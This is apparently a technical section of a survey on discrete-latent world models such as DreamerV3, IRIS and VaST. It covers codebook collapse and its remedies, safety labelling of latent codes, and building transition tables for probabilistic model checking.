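DreamerV2 and DreamerV3 have no codebook vectors that could fall behind. Their categorical latents are exposed to posterior collapse, in which the code stops carrying information about the observation. The training penalty on differences between the encoder's distribution $q$ and the transition predictor's distribution $p$ is a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

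$$\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p) = \sum_z q(z \mid h, x) \ln \frac{q(z \mid h, x)}{p(z \mid h)}.$$

If this KL is zero for every image $x$, the encoder's distribution equals one computed without the image. More generally, the average KL is an upper bound on the information the code adds about the image beyond what the recurrent state $h$ already contains.

Counting how often each class occurs can't detect the failure. If $q$ and $p$ are both uniform over 32 classes, every class occurs equally often, so usage looks perfect even though the code is pure noise.

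The KL can fall because the predictor learns to match the encoder, which is useful, or because the encoder discards information to match a poor predictor. KL balancing, which DreamerV2 uses, favours the first:

$$0.8\,\mathrm{KL}(\mathrm{sg}[q] \,\|\, p) + 0.2\,\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, \mathrm{sg}[p]).$$

The first term trains only the predictor and the second only the encoder, so the KL penalty is weighted four times as heavily for the predictor. DreamerV3 also uses free bits, which replace each KL term with $\max(1, \mathrm{KL})$, measured in nats (1 nat is about 1.44 bits). Below 1 nat per step, the penalty is constant and has no gradient, so it no longer pushes information out of the code. Free bits do not push information back in, so that depends on the reconstruction and prediction losses.

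A VQ-VAE does not have this pressure. Its encoder is deterministic and its training assumes a uniform distribution over the $K$ entries, so the KL is $\ln K$ per token whatever the encoder outputs. Robine and colleagues consider this a practical advantage on Atari, where the right KL weight for an ordinary variational autoencoder differs from game to game.

### Usage, perplexity and distortion

Let $p_k$ be the share of tokens that select entry $k$. The two usual measures are

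$$\text{usage} = \frac{\text{number of entries with } p_k > 0}{K}, \qquad \text{perplexity} = e^{H}, \quad H = -\sum_k p_k \ln p_k.$$

Perplexity is the number of equally frequent entries that would give the same entropy $H$. If four entries account for 97%, 1%, 1% and 1% of tokens, then

$$H = -0.97 \ln 0.97 - 3 \times 0.01 \ln 0.01 \approx 0.168,$$

and the perplexity is about 1.18. Usage of a four-entry codebook would be 100%.

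Usage is a lenient measure because published figures normally count an entry if it occurs even once in the validation data. ImageNet has 50,000 validation images, so at 256 tokens per image each entry has 12.8 million chances to occur. Perplexity, by contrast, gives rare entries little weight. If one of the rare entries in the example disappears and its 1% goes to the common one, perplexity only falls from 1.18 to 1.12, even if the lost entry was the one that showed an obstacle.

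Fang, Mou and colleagues (2026) prove in *A Unified Rate-Distortion Perspective on Vector, Product, and Scalar Quantization* that, under mild conditions, a quantizer with the smallest possible distortion uses every entry. Distortion is the mean squared distance between the encoder's outputs and the vectors that replace them. If an entry were unused, one could reduce the distortion by splitting a group of unequal outputs in two and giving each half its own vector. The result does not apply when $K$ or fewer vectors represent the outputs exactly, so low usage is not always a fault.

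This exception matters for small environments. The walled grid world of Meyer and colleagues has one image for each of its 172 states, so the encoder can produce at most $172 \times 9 = 1{,}548$ different vectors. Many positions look the same in many states, so the true number is probably below the codebook's 1,024 entries. Some entries should therefore remain unused.

Full usage doesn't imply low distortion either. If a codebook has two entries for outputs at 0, 1, 100 and 101, grouping 0 with 1 and 100 with 101 gives a mean squared error of 0.25. Grouping 0 with 100 and 1 with 101 also uses both entries, but gives an error of 2,500. In experiments by Fang and colleagues, distortion tracked reconstruction quality much more closely than usage did.

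Distortion depends on scale, though. If an encoder halves all its outputs, the smallest achievable distortion falls to a quarter of its previous value without any gain in information. Dividing distortion by the variance of the outputs removes this effect and makes checkpoints easier to compare.

### What collapse does to verification

Collapse helps model checking by reducing the number of possible codes, but that number stays large unless nearly all entries fall out of use. If 64 of 512 entries remain in use, each of 16 tokens still carries 6 bits, which leaves $2^{96}$ codes (about $7.9 \times 10^{28}$) instead of $2^{144}$. Even four entries allow $2^{32}$ codes, about 4.3 billion. Two entries reduce the count to 65,536, but such a model would have lost most of the information in the frames.

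The transition network usually still has an output for each of the 512 entries, including the unused ones, and a softmax, the function that turns scores into probabilities, gives each a positive probability. Unused entries can therefore reappear as possible successors unless someone removes them and rescales the remaining probabilities.

Merging different situations into one code is the more serious problem. Suppose a cart's recordings show an obstacle in 1% of corridor frames. Driving on causes a collision with probability 0.5 if there is an obstacle, and never otherwise. If both kinds of frame have the same code, driving on has a collision probability of 0.005 in a model fitted to the recordings. But a policy that heads for the obstacle collides half the time. The merged model has no separate state for frames with an obstacle, so the checker's maximum collision probability over all policies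 can be far too low.

Some merging is welcome, because under bisimulation two frames can share a code if they differ only in an irrelevant detail, such as the colour of a wall. But collapse merges frames regardless of their futures, and a rare object can get lost for the same reason as the tiny ball in Video Pinball. The data also contain few examples of rare events. In the random walks of Meyer and colleagues, for example, the agent could pick up the key at most once per episode and often didn't.

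### Remedies

The simplest remedy sets a selected entry to a moving average of the outputs assigned to it, instead of updating it with a gradient. *Enhancing Vector Quantization with Distributional Matching* points out that an entry with no assigned outputs is still not updated. With this remedy, Zhu and colleagues measured 4.5% usage of a 65,536-entry codebook on ImageNet, while Lu, Koyun and colleagues measured 100% usage of codebooks with up to 8,912 entries on photos of faces. The experiments used different images, networks and codebook sizes, so the figures do not show which of these caused the difference.

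Restarts deal with unused entries directly. *Finite Scalar Quantization* (Mentzer, Minnen and colleagues, 2023) describes a version that resets an entry to a current encoder output when the entry's usage becomes low. This puts the entry back among the outputs, at least temporarily, but it also changes what the token means, so restarts have to end before anyone labels codes or learns transitions between them.

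Mentzer and colleagues avoid the problem by not learning a codebook at all. Finite scalar quantization (FSQ) reduces the encoder's output to a few numbers, usually fewer than ten, and rounds each to one of $L$ levels. For odd $L$, the rounding is

$$\hat z_i = \mathrm{round}\!\left(\lfloor L/2 \rfloor \tanh(z_i)\right).$$

With $L = 5$ and $z_i = 0.6$, the product is $2 \times 0.537 = 1.07$, which rounds to 1. The possible results are −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2. Four such numbers with 8, 5, 5 and 5 levels give an implied codebook of 1,000 entries. The grid is fixed, so its points cannot lag behind the encoder, and minimizing the reconstruction loss tends to spread the encoder's outputs over them. In an image generator, FSQ used all its entries, while a learned codebook of 1,024 entries used 81%, even with an extra loss to increase usage. Across the tasks Mentzer and colleagues tested, FSQ scored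 about 0.5 to 3% worse on the quality measures.

In the robot model of Scannell and colleagues, each code entry combines two numbers on a fixed grid, one with 5 levels and one with 3, so it has 15 possible values. The fixed grid also removes two loss terms, and Scannell and colleagues say this makes early training more stable.

Lookup-free quantization (LFQ) keeps only the sign of each number, so 16 numbers give $2^{16} = 65{,}536$ entries and the signs form the index. *Discrete Tokenization for Multimodal LLMs* (2025) compares it with FSQ and binary spherical quantization, which also uses two values per number but places the vectors on a sphere. FSQ and LFQ divide the space into axis-aligned boxes.

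Zhu and colleagues' SimVQ keeps a codebook but updates all its entries together. It freezes a matrix $C$ of random vectors and uses the rows of $CW$ as the codebook, where $W$ is a learned square matrix. A gradient from any selected entry changes $W$, which can move every other entry. For vectors of length 128, $W$ has 16,384 learned parameters, compared with 8.4 million in an ordinary codebook of 65,536 entries. SimVQ used 100% of its codebook at both 65,536 and 262,144 entries.

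Lu, Koyun and colleagues object that a linear map of frozen vectors generally cannot reach the positions that k-means would find. Their TransVQ replaces $W$ with a small transformer. They compared the two methods on the face images using reconstruction FID, which compares the statistics of two sets of images; lower is better. With 8,912 entries of length 3, SimVQ scored 21.69 and TransVQ scored 17.35. With vectors of length 64, the scores were closer, at 14.37 for SimVQ and 13.70 for TransVQ. Both methods used every entry in both cases.

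Fifty, Junkins and colleagues (2024), in *Restructuring Vector Quantization with the Rotation Trick*, leave the lookup alone and change the gradient. The usual method copies the same gradient to all outputs that share an entry. The rotation trick expresses the step from output $e$ to entry $q$ as a rotation $R$ and a rescaling,

$$\tilde q = \frac{\lVert q \rVert}{\lVert e \rVert} R\, e,$$

and treats both as constants on the way back. The gradient then depends on where $e$ lies, so it can push outputs that share an entry apart and some of them into the regions of other entries. On ImageNet, usage in one model rose from 2% to 27%, and the quantization error fell by two orders of magnitude. Nearly three quarters of the entries still remained unused.

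The more recent methods deal with the encoder's drift or its consequences. *Enhancing Vector Quantization with Distributional Matching* adds a loss that aligns the distribution of the entries with that of the outputs, and claims 100% usage. NS-VQ, the other method of Lu, Koyun and colleagues, moves unselected entries as well as the selected one towards each output, with weights that decrease with distance. NSVQ, the later method of Lu, Guo and colleagues, combines a similar loss with restarts, and freezes the encoder once the commitment term has gone 10 epochs (passes through the training data) without a new low.

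| Method | What it changes | Reported usage | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain codebook | nothing | 1.4% | ImageNet, 65,536 entries |
| Moving averages | how selected entries move | 4.5% | ImageNet, 65,536 entries |
| Moving averages | how selected entries move | 100% | faces, up to 8,912 entries |
| Restarts, added to the NSVQ loss | position of unused entries | from 99.1% to 100% | ImageNet, 65,536 entries |
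| FSQ | fixed grid, several levels | 100% | ImageNet, 64,000 entries |
| LFQ | fixed grid, two levels | 100% | ImageNet, 65,536 entries |
| SimVQ | all entries move through one matrix | 100% | ImageNet, up to 262,144 entries |
| Rotation trick | gradient to the encoder | from 2% to 27% | ImageNet, a different model |
| NS-VQ and TransVQ | unselected entries move too | 100% | faces, up to 8,912 entries |
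| NSVQ | nearby entries move, restarts, frozen encoder | 100% | ImageNet, 65,536 entries |

These results are on photographs, mostly with codebooks much larger than those of the world models described so far. Mentzer and colleagues found that learned codebooks did worse than FSQ only above about 1,000 entries. But small codebooks can also have unused entries. In tests by Lu, Koyun and colleagues, one standard method with vectors of length 64 used 66% of the entries in a codebook of 64 and only 3% in a codebook of 1,024.

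Full usage alone doesn't show which method is best. Among methods that use every entry, Lu, Guo and colleagues list ImageNet reconstruction FIDs from 2.10 for NSVQ to 2.88 for LFQ. For model checking, every additional entry in use adds possible states, so it makes more sense to look for the smallest codebook that preserves the distinctions in the property than to aim for full usage. FSQ is a convenient starting point because its codebook size is easy to set and it needs no restarts. Freezing the encoder is useful with any learned codebook because it removes one source of changes in the tokens' meaning.

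### When one situation has many codes

A codebook with every entry in use can have the opposite fault of splitting one real situation into many codes. The argument of Fang and colleagues suggests that an extra entry reduces distortion most where outputs vary most, which may be in a flickering background. A little image noise can also change the token of an output near the boundary between two entries. If each of 16 tokens switches independently between two entries, a single situation has $2^{16} = 65{,}536$ codes. Frame stacks and randomly sampled codes, as in DreamerV2, also cause splitting.

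Splitting one situation into several codes is usually less dangerous than merging different situations into one code. If all the codes of a situation have the same label and lead to the same futures, splitting makes the model larger but doesn't change the checker's result. In practice, splitting also divides the data among the codes. If a situation has 65,536 codes and is visited a thousand times, most of its codes are never observed, so frequencies counted per code are unreliable, and a network's predictions may differ between codes that should be equivalent.

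Entropy gives a way to separate the two faults. Let $S$ be the true state of the environment and $Z$ the complete code. $H(S \mid Z)$ is the uncertainty about the state that remains when one knows the code, so it measures merging. $H(Z \mid S)$ is the uncertainty about the code given the state, which measures splitting. They satisfy

$$H(Z) = H(S) - H(S \mid Z) + H(Z \mid S).$$

For four equally likely states, with entropies in bits:

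| Assignment of codes | Perplexity of $Z$ | $H(S \mid Z)$ | $H(Z \mid S)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| one code per state | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| two states share each code | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| two codes per state, none shared | 8 | 0 | 1 |
| each pair of states shares two codes at random | 4 | 1 | 1 |

The first and last rows have the same perplexity, although the first assignment is perfect and the last both merges and splits. The effects of these two faults on perplexity cancel, so we can't distinguish the assignments by perplexity alone.

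### A test procedure

Testing can begin during training, by logging usage and perplexity on a fixed set of frames at every checkpoint. Both are logged for all tokens together and for each position in the frame, since a position that always shows the same wall needs only one codebook entry. The log should also include distortion divided by the variance of the encoder's outputs. Two other useful measures, from Lu, Guo and colleagues, are drift (the root-mean-square change in the encoder's outputs since the last checkpoint) and assignment churn (the share of tokens that have changed). Once the encoder and the codebook are both frozen, churn on the same frames should be zero.

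For categorical latents, it helps to log the KL per step and to compute, for each variable, the entropy of the encoder's average distribution minus the average entropy of its individual distributions. This difference is the information that the variable carries about the encoder's input. With 32 classes, a variable that is uniform for every input scores $5 - 5 = 0$ bits, and one that selects each class equally often and with certainty scores $5 - 0 = 5$ bits. Because the input includes the recurrent state, only the KL gives an upper bound on the information that comes from the image alone.

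After training, the tests need several kinds of data:

- Held-out frames from the training policy give the usual usage figures.
- Frames from other policies, including some that seek out danger, cover states that a maximum over all policies may visit.
- Pairs of simulator states that differ only in a fact relevant to the property, such as an obstacle ahead, test for merging.
- Repeated images of one state with different noise or backgrounds test for splitting.
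- Imagined sequences show whether the transition model produces entries that no real frame does.

If the encoder is random, each image needs several samples. Estimating the entropies $H(S \mid Z)$ and $H(Z \mid S)$ also requires repeated visits. When almost every recorded code occurs only once, that alone makes a direct estimate of $H(S \mid Z)$ close to zero.

| Pattern | Likely meaning | What to do |
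|---|---|---|
| low usage, low distortion, relevant pairs have different codes | the environment needs few entries | remove the unused entries |
| usage falls while drift and distortion rise | codebook collapse | retrain with FSQ or another remedy |
| high usage, low perplexity | a few entries dominate | inspect the frames behind the rare entries |
| high usage, relevant pairs share a code | merging despite full usage | add tokens, or train on more of the rare cases |
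| one state has many codes | splitting | use fewer entries, or reduce irrelevant variation |
| KL near zero although images contain new information | posterior collapse | reduce the penalty on the encoder |
| imagined sequences contain entries that no frame uses | the transition model leaves the encoded data | exclude those entries and measure the probability removed |

The test with relevant pairs deserves the most effort because it directly checks whether the codes preserve the distinction that the property depends on. If none of 300 independently drawn pairs shares a code, the true rate of shared codes is below about 1% with 95% confidence. This bound applies only to pairs drawn in the same way, so pairs from an easy part of the environment provide little evidence about the rest.

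## Attaching safety labels to codes

A model checker can't use a model's codes until someone has labelled them, even if the codes separate every frame with a collision from every frame without one. The labels have to come from the environment. *Do Androids Dream of Electric Fences?* (He, León and Belardinelli, 2021) assumes that the environment reports at every step whether the agent has violated its safety specification. A simulator can compute this from its internal variables, and a person can annotate recordings of a physical robot. Someone must then transfer the labels from the recorded situations to the codes.

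### Three ways to label a code

One way to label a code is to decode it to an image and have a person or an image classifier judge the image. In Dreamer models, the image predictor also needs the recurrent state, so a code can't be decoded on its own. Where the decoder takes only the code as input, the method still fails on objects that the decoder leaves out. *Object-Centric World Models from Few-Shot Annotations for Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Jelley and colleagues, 2025) shows such omissions in STORM, a transformer world model with categorical latents, on the video game Hollow Knight. STORM reconstructs the background correctly but misses the player's character and the opponent, because large static areas dominate the pixel error. A classifier applied to these reconstructions would not detect contact between the two characters.

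Decoding also hides the rarer situations when one code covers several. The loss that trains the IRIS decoder includes the absolute difference between each pixel and its reconstruction, and the median minimizes a sum of absolute differences. If 95 of the 100 frames behind a code show empty road at some pixel and 5 show an obstacle, this part of the loss is lowest when the decoder outputs empty road. A squared error would be lowest at the mean, in which the obstacle has a 5% weight.

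Zhang and colleagues deal with missing objects by annotating them in 6 to 12 frames. A pretrained segmentation network then tracks the objects through the video, and each object gets its own categorical latents. These separate latents should make labels about the objects easier to read, but each object adds 16 variables with 16 classes each, or 64 bits, to the code.

A violation head is a small network that reads the latent state instead of an image and outputs the probability that the state is unsafe. He et al. added one to Dreamer so that the agent could avoid actions with dangerous predicted outcomes, and trained it jointly with the rest of the world model. Joint training has an advantage over adding a head later because the head's loss can push safety information into the latents. Other objectives may not preserve that information. *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency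 Constraints* (2026) notes that latents shaped by reward may lose information that other tasks need.

He and colleagues' labeling head takes both the recurrent state and the code as input, so it labels the pair rather than the code alone. They warn that if the world model is inaccurate, the head will label some safe states as unsafe and some unsafe states as safe. They also acknowledge that their approach lacks the formal guarantees of earlier methods.

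Even a perfectly trained head depends on a choice of weights. Unsafe frames are rare, so He and colleagues use a weighted loss. Suppose that a share $p$ of the frames behind a latent state is unsafe and that each unsafe frame counts $w$ times. The output $q$ that minimizes the cross-entropy $-wp\ln q-(1-p)\ln(1-q)$ is

$$q = \frac{wp}{wp + 1 - p}.$$

For $p = 0.05$ and $w = 1$, the output is 0.05, so a threshold of 0.5 labels the state safe. Raising $w$ to 19 raises the output to 0.5, and any larger weight changes the label to unsafe. The output is therefore a probability of danger only if $w = 1$ or someone undoes the weighting.

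Tabulation runs the encoder over recorded frames whose true labels are known and counts the safe and unsafe frames for each code, so it needs neither a decoder nor a head. It is the only one of the three methods that shows directly when the same code covers both safe and unsafe frames. However, it provides no evidence about codes that never occurred in the recordings and little evidence about codes that occurred only a few times. If a code occurred ten times, each in an independent episode, and was safe every time, the 95% upper confidence bound on its share of unsafe frames would still be 26%.

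### Whether tokens stand for objects

All three methods label one code at a time, which is infeasible for $10^{43}$ codes. Labelling would be much easier if particular tokens stood for particular objects. A rule such as "unsafe if position 8 holds one of these five tokens" would then label every code at once, including codes that don't appear in any recording.

Lu's bachelor thesis at RWTH Aachen, *On Learning Representations in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025), tested a version of this idea on IRIS. The hypothesis was that each attribute of an object, such as the ball's position, has a fixed set of token positions whose values determine it. Lu trained IRIS on four Atari games, with 512 codebook entries and 16 token positions per frame, and recorded 100 episodes per game. A program that reads the emulator's memory supplied the true object positions.

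Lu then looked for the relevant positions in two ways:

- **Clustering.** Lu grouped similar codebook vectors into 25 to 37 clusters, depending on the game. Among frames that differed in only one attribute, Lu counted how often the token at each position moved to another cluster.
- **Permutation importance.** A random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, learned to predict the attribute from the 16 tokens. Lu shuffled the tokens at one position across the test frames and measured how much the error grew.

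The table lists the positions each method picked, numbered from 0 to 15. "Selected frames" are the groups Lu used for the clustering method.

| Game and attribute | Clustering | Importance, all frames | Importance, selected frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout, ball | 12, 13, 14, 15 | 8 | 8 |
| ChopperCommand, player | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 0 | 9 |
| DemonAttack, player | 1, 4, 5, 6, 7, 11, 12 | 15 | 13 |
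| Pong, player | 3, 7, 11, 15 | 3, 7 | 1 |
| Pong, opponent | 4, 5, 8, 9, 12, 13 | 12 | 8 |

The methods overlap only in Pong. There the clustering result for the player makes sense, because positions 3, 7, 11 and 15 form the right-hand column, counting row by row, and the player's paddle moves along the right edge. Elsewhere the methods disagree completely, and permutation importance gives different results for different sets of frames in four of the five rows.

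Lu also changed single tokens and compared the decoded images. In Breakout, putting token 191 at position 8 altered the paddle and, in one frame, the ball. The location and shape of the change depended on the other 15 tokens. Position 8 was also the most important one for predicting the paddle. A trained player keeps the paddle near the ball, so a random forest may partly infer the ball's position from the paddle's, though the thesis does not test this. A labelling rule built on that correlation would fail for policies that let the ball pass, and a maximum over all policies includes them.

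The thesis is weak evidence for any general claim about discrete codes. Lu reports relying on visual judgment of images to choose the clustering and on trial and error to set the number of clusters. Lu also notes that shrinking the frames blurred the ball, so some token changes reflect how it looks rather than where it is. Lu considers the importance results more promising but says they need validation, for instance by training predictors on subsets of the positions.

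In *What Do World Models Learn in RL?*, Zhang (2026) tested whether the same architecture's internal vectors, taken as a whole, contain the positions of objects. Zhang fitted probes (simple models that predict a known quantity from a network's internal values) to 10,000 frames each of Breakout and Pong. In Breakout, linear probes explained over 99% of the variance in the paddle's position, 85% in the ball's horizontal position and 58% in its vertical position. In Pong, they explained at least 95% for the ball. The information is largely present even if no single entry in the code holds it, so a labelling method should read the entire code. However, whether the player has missed the ball in Breakout depends on the ball's vertical position, for which the typical error is about 65% of the standard deviation, since $\sqrt{1 - 0.58} \approx 0.65$.

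The best evidence for categorical latents comes from *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models* (Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider, 2026), which probed DreamerV3 and two models with continuous latents on three simple control tasks, with four training runs per condition. Position errors were mostly between 0 and 7% of the errors of a control probe trained on shuffled targets, while velocity errors were between 3 and 22%. In the cart-and-pole task, the model's prediction errors grew at high speeds, and such errors could occur even when reward was high. A label such as "touching the wall" should therefore be easier to attach than "approaching the wall too fast". The DreamerV3 probes took the recurrent state and the class probabilities as input, so the sampled codes alone may hold less of this information.

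### The label-agreement test

Probes measure how well one can predict a quantity on average. A model checker needs something stricter, namely the assumption of Delgrange and colleagues that every environment state has the same labels as its code. The label-agreement test checks this on recorded data. Let $n_c$ be the number of frames with code $c$ and $u_c$ the number of those that are unsafe. Two numbers summarize the result:

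$$A = \frac{\sum_c \max(u_c,\, n_c - u_c)}{\sum_c n_c}, \qquad M = \frac{\sum_{c:\,0<u_c<n_c} u_c}{\sum_c u_c}.$$

$A$ is the share of frames whose label matches the majority label of their code. $M$ is the share of unsafe frames whose code also covers safe frames. The assumption holds on the recorded frames if $A = 1$, or equivalently $M = 0$.

$A$ alone is misleading when unsafe frames are rare. If 50 of 10,000 frames are unsafe and each of the 50 is assigned to a code whose frames are mostly safe, majority labeling marks every code as safe. $A$ is still 99.5% because only 50 frames are mislabeled, but $M$ is 100% because every unsafe frame is missed.

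Both numbers, like a direct estimate of $H(S \mid Z)$, look perfect if every code occurs only once. The remedy is to fill the table from one set of episodes, test it on another, and report how many test frames have a code with no row in the table. If the finite MDP's state contains more than the code, such as a discrete memory value, the counts must be kept for each complete state.

Mixed codes also undermine the guarantees for latent models. For a given policy and a discount factor $\gamma$ below 1, Delgrange and colleagues bound the average label-related difference between the environment and the latent model by $\gamma L_P/(1-\gamma)$, where $L_P$ is the average transition error. The formula has no term for wrong labels. If codebook collapse gives every frame the same code, the model always predicts the next code correctly, so $L_P = 0$ and the bound is zero, even though the model can't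 distinguish a crash from normal driving.

### A code with 95 safe frames and 5 unsafe ones

A cart starts in a state with two actions, slow and fast. After either action, it enters code $m$ with probability 0.4 and otherwise goes straight to the goal. The recordings contain 100 frames with code $m$, 50 after each action. All 50 frames after "slow" are safe, while 5 of the 50 after "fast" show a collision. The cart always reaches the goal from the safe frames. The estimated probability of a collision is therefore 0 for "slow" and $0.4 \times 5/50 = 0.04$ for "fast".

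| Treatment of $m$ | Probability of "unsafe" with slow | With fast | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| label it safe | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| label it unsafe | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| split it, 5% unsafe on every arrival | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| split it and count arrivals per action | 0 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

The majority label removes the danger from the model. The cautious label overstates the maximum tenfold and makes the two actions look equally bad. If a cart passes through $m$ on every route to its goal, the cautious label gives a collision probability of 1, so the check is useless.

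Splitting gives the right answer only if the transitions into each half are also worked out. Applying the overall share of 5% to every arrival halves the maximum, because that share depends on how often the recorded policy chose each action. With only 5 collisions in 50 arrivals, the 95% confidence interval for the share is also wide, at about 3% to 22%, so the maximum could be anywhere from 0.013 to 0.087.

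Delgrange and colleagues build the split into the model before training. They reserve one bit of the code for each proposition and write the true label into it, so states with different labels never share a code. The transition model learns to predict these bits with the rest of the code. Each proposition at most doubles the number of codes. The encoder needs the true label of every state it encodes, even when the policy runs in the real environment. Adding the bits to a finished world model means retraining its transition predictor, which has only learned to predict the old codes.

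### Codes that no frame produced

Recordings cover only a tiny part of the possible codes. The transition model may predict a code that appears in no recording, and the checker then needs a label for it.

A plausible decoded image is no evidence that a code corresponds to a real situation. Lu assembled codes from codebook entries that had never occurred in the recorded Breakout frames, and the decoder still produced plausible images of the game. Lu suspects that the decoder itself supplies most of the picture and that tokens make only small changes to it. Training adjusts the decoder only on codes that the encoder produces from real frames, and the same is true of a violation head. Their outputs for all other codes come from the same weights but have never been corrected.

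An unseen code may represent a real situation that the recordings missed, or a familiar situation encoded differently because of a little image noise. In both cases the code has a true label, which more data could reveal. But the code may also be a prediction error, such as a code that combines eight tokens from a frame with the ball on the left and eight from a frame with the ball on the right. Such a code has no true label because it matches no state of the game.

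Borrowing the label of the most similar known code is risky too, because two codes that differ in a single token can show the paddle in different places. Another option is to decode the unseen code into an image, label the image, and encode it again. If this gives a different code, the image does not represent the original code and its label should not count. Getting the same code back means the image is consistent with the code, but the situation it shows may still be impossible.

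An unseen code is best labelled "unknown", a separate proposition. The query `Pmax=? [F ("unsafe" | "unknown")]` then treats every unknown code as unsafe. To get a lower figure, one can make the unknown codes absorbing and query "unsafe" alone. The difference between the two results shows how much the answer depends on missing labels, and it can grow quickly with the number of steps. If each step has a 1% chance of producing an unseen code, the chance of meeting one within 15 steps is $1 - 0.99^{15}$, or about 14%.

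## Building the transition table

Labelled codes give a model checker the states of a finite MDP, but not the transitions between them. For each state-action pair, the checker needs a row listing the possible next states and their probabilities. One can get these probabilities by counting how often each code followed each pair in the recordings, or by taking them from the world model's transition predictor.

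A table built from counts estimates how the real environment moves from code to code, while one built from the predictor's probabilities describes the world model, including its mistakes. Where the recordings have no data, the count table is empty, but the predictor still gives probabilities, which may be wrong. A Dreamer code alone is an incomplete state, so its row in both tables is an average over histories.

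### Counting transitions between codes

Corneil, Gerstner and Brea (2018), in *Efficient Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning with Variational State Tabulation*, built a whole agent on counted transitions. Their method, VaST, maps recent images to a string of $d$ bits. An encoder network outputs one probability per bit, and VaST rounds each to 0 or 1, so the same images always give the same code. For each step of the agent, VaST adds 1 to the count $N(s, a, s')$ for the old code, the action and the new code. The estimated transition probability is

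$$\hat P(s' \mid s, a) = \frac{N(s, a, s')}{N(s, a)},$$

where $N(s, a)$ is the number of times the agent took action $a$ in code $s$. A planning algorithm then computes the value of each action from the table.

The encoder keeps learning while the table grows, so VaST has to revise old counts. Suppose the agent passed through codes A, B and C, and the encoder later assigns the image it had coded as B to code D. VaST then deletes the transitions A to B and B to C and adds A to D and D to C. For model checking, freezing the encoder and counting once is simpler.

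VaST also trains a transition network, but only to shape the encoder. Corneil and colleagues had three reasons for not reading the table from it:

- During training, the network works with relaxed codes, whose entries can lie anywhere between 0 and 1.
- It draws each bit of the next code independently, given the current code and the action.
- It learns slowly by gradient descent, and they wanted the agent to use a new transition at once.

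Slow learning doesn't matter after training, and Dreamer's predictor works with exact classes. But it draws its variables independently, so it can assign probability to impossible codes.

In the main tests, which took place in 3D mazes, the agent saw exactly the same frame as in an earlier episode only 0.05 to 0.3% of the time, so a table of raw images would have stayed almost empty. With codes, the agent often returned to the same pairs of code and action, even with 64 bits, which allow $1.8 \times 10^{19}$ codes. Corneil and colleagues compared codes of 16, 24, 32 and 64 bits. Agents with 64-bit codes tended to level off at a lower reward than those with 32-bit codes, although they learned faster early on in the more complex maze. For smaller mazes, 8 to 16 bits were enough. The share of pairs that the agent revisits is therefore a better guide to whether counting will work than the number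 of possible codes, and it is easy to log.

In a harder version of the maze, six regions each had a 25% chance of giving a penalty at every step. VaST clearly outperformed the other agents there, so its table contained enough information to plan around a random danger. However, planning only requires the table to rank the actions correctly, while a model checker reports the probability itself.

Corneil and colleagues also trained VaST on Pong, once with only the current frame as input and once with the last three frames as well. With the extra frames, the agent learned significantly faster on average and the transition prediction loss was lower, but the reconstruction error was the same. So if the states leave out the direction of motion, the transition loss may reveal it even when the reconstruction error does not. It is therefore worth comparing encoders with and without history before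 filling a table.

Corneil and colleagues had less initial success with other Atari games. They suspect, but didn't test, that many of these games resemble deterministic trees, in which every state has exactly one predecessor. In a tree, different histories never lead to the same state, so a state recurs only if the agent repeats every action since the start. Most counts therefore stay at one, however long the recording. In a maze, by contrast, many routes lead to the same position and orientation. The encoding could also cause some of the tree structure, since a code that fully records a score display would differ between otherwise identical moments.

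### What a count of one is worth

A planner can gain a lot from a single observation. In one VaST experiment, Corneil and colleagues added a teleporter to a maze after 400,000 training steps and led each agent through it once. The agents began to use the shortcut regularly about 20,000 steps later on average. Without the demonstration, only two of five agents found it. Trusting one observation is reasonable for an agent that keeps acting, because later visits correct its mistakes, but a model checker makes no later visits that could correct them.

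If a pair of code and action occurs once in the recordings, its row contains one successor with probability 1. The exact 95% confidence interval for that probability runs from 0.025 to 1. If the same successor follows in all of $n$ independent trials, the lower limit is $0.025^{1/n}$.

| Visits, all with the same successor | Lower limit for one step | Ten such steps at the lower limit |
|---|---|---|
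| 1 | 0.025 | $10^{-16}$ |
| 10 | 0.69 | 0.025 |
| 100 | 0.964 | 0.69 |
| 1,000 | 0.996 | 0.964 |

The last column is pessimistic because ten rows are unlikely to be at their limits together. Even so, the counts barely constrain the probability of a path whose ten transitions each occurred once. The same intervals limit what a table can rule out, since the probability of a collision could still be as high as 3.6% after 100 visits without one.

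Collecting a hundred visits per row takes many steps. The VaST agents took up to 2 million steps in the mazes. Spread evenly, those steps would give 100 visits to each of 20,000 code-action pairs, or about 6,700 codes with three actions each. Real visits are uneven, and the dangerous rows are likely to be among the least visited.

Some rows have no data. VaST's planner considers only actions that the agent has already tried in a given code. A checker that did the same would ignore actions that the recording policy avoided, possibly because they were dangerous, and the maximum it computed would be too low. When VaST acts in the maze, it estimates the value of an untried action from the codes that differ in the fewest bits. This estimate is reasonable for choosing actions but not for filling in a transition row, because codes that differ in one bit can have different futures. An untried action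 needs a transition to a state labelled "unknown", the proposition for codes without a reliable label.

The Good–Turing estimate gives a rough idea of how incomplete a count table is. The probability that the next step takes a new transition is about the share of recorded steps whose transition occurred exactly once. If 3,000 of 10,000 recorded steps have such transitions, about 30% of further steps under the same policy will take transitions that are not in the table. This share should fall as the recording grows. If it stays high, the environment may be tree-like, or the encoder may be splitting each situation into many codes.

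### Reading a row from the network

The transition predictor can supply a row for any state, whether or not it occurred in the recordings. In Dreamer models, the predictor takes the next recurrent state $h'$ and outputs a separate distribution for each of the 32 variables. The probability of a complete code $z' = (z'_1, \dots, z'_{32})$ is their product:

$$p(z' \mid h') = \prod_{i=1}^{32} p_i(z'_i \mid h').$$

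With two variables of two classes each, and distributions (0.9, 0.1) and (0.8, 0.2), the row's four entries are 0.72, 0.18, 0.08 and 0.02. With 32 variables of 32 classes each, the network outputs $32 \times 32 = 1{,}024$ probabilities, but the row they define has $32^{32}$ entries. In exact arithmetic, a softmax never outputs zero, so all of these entries are positive.

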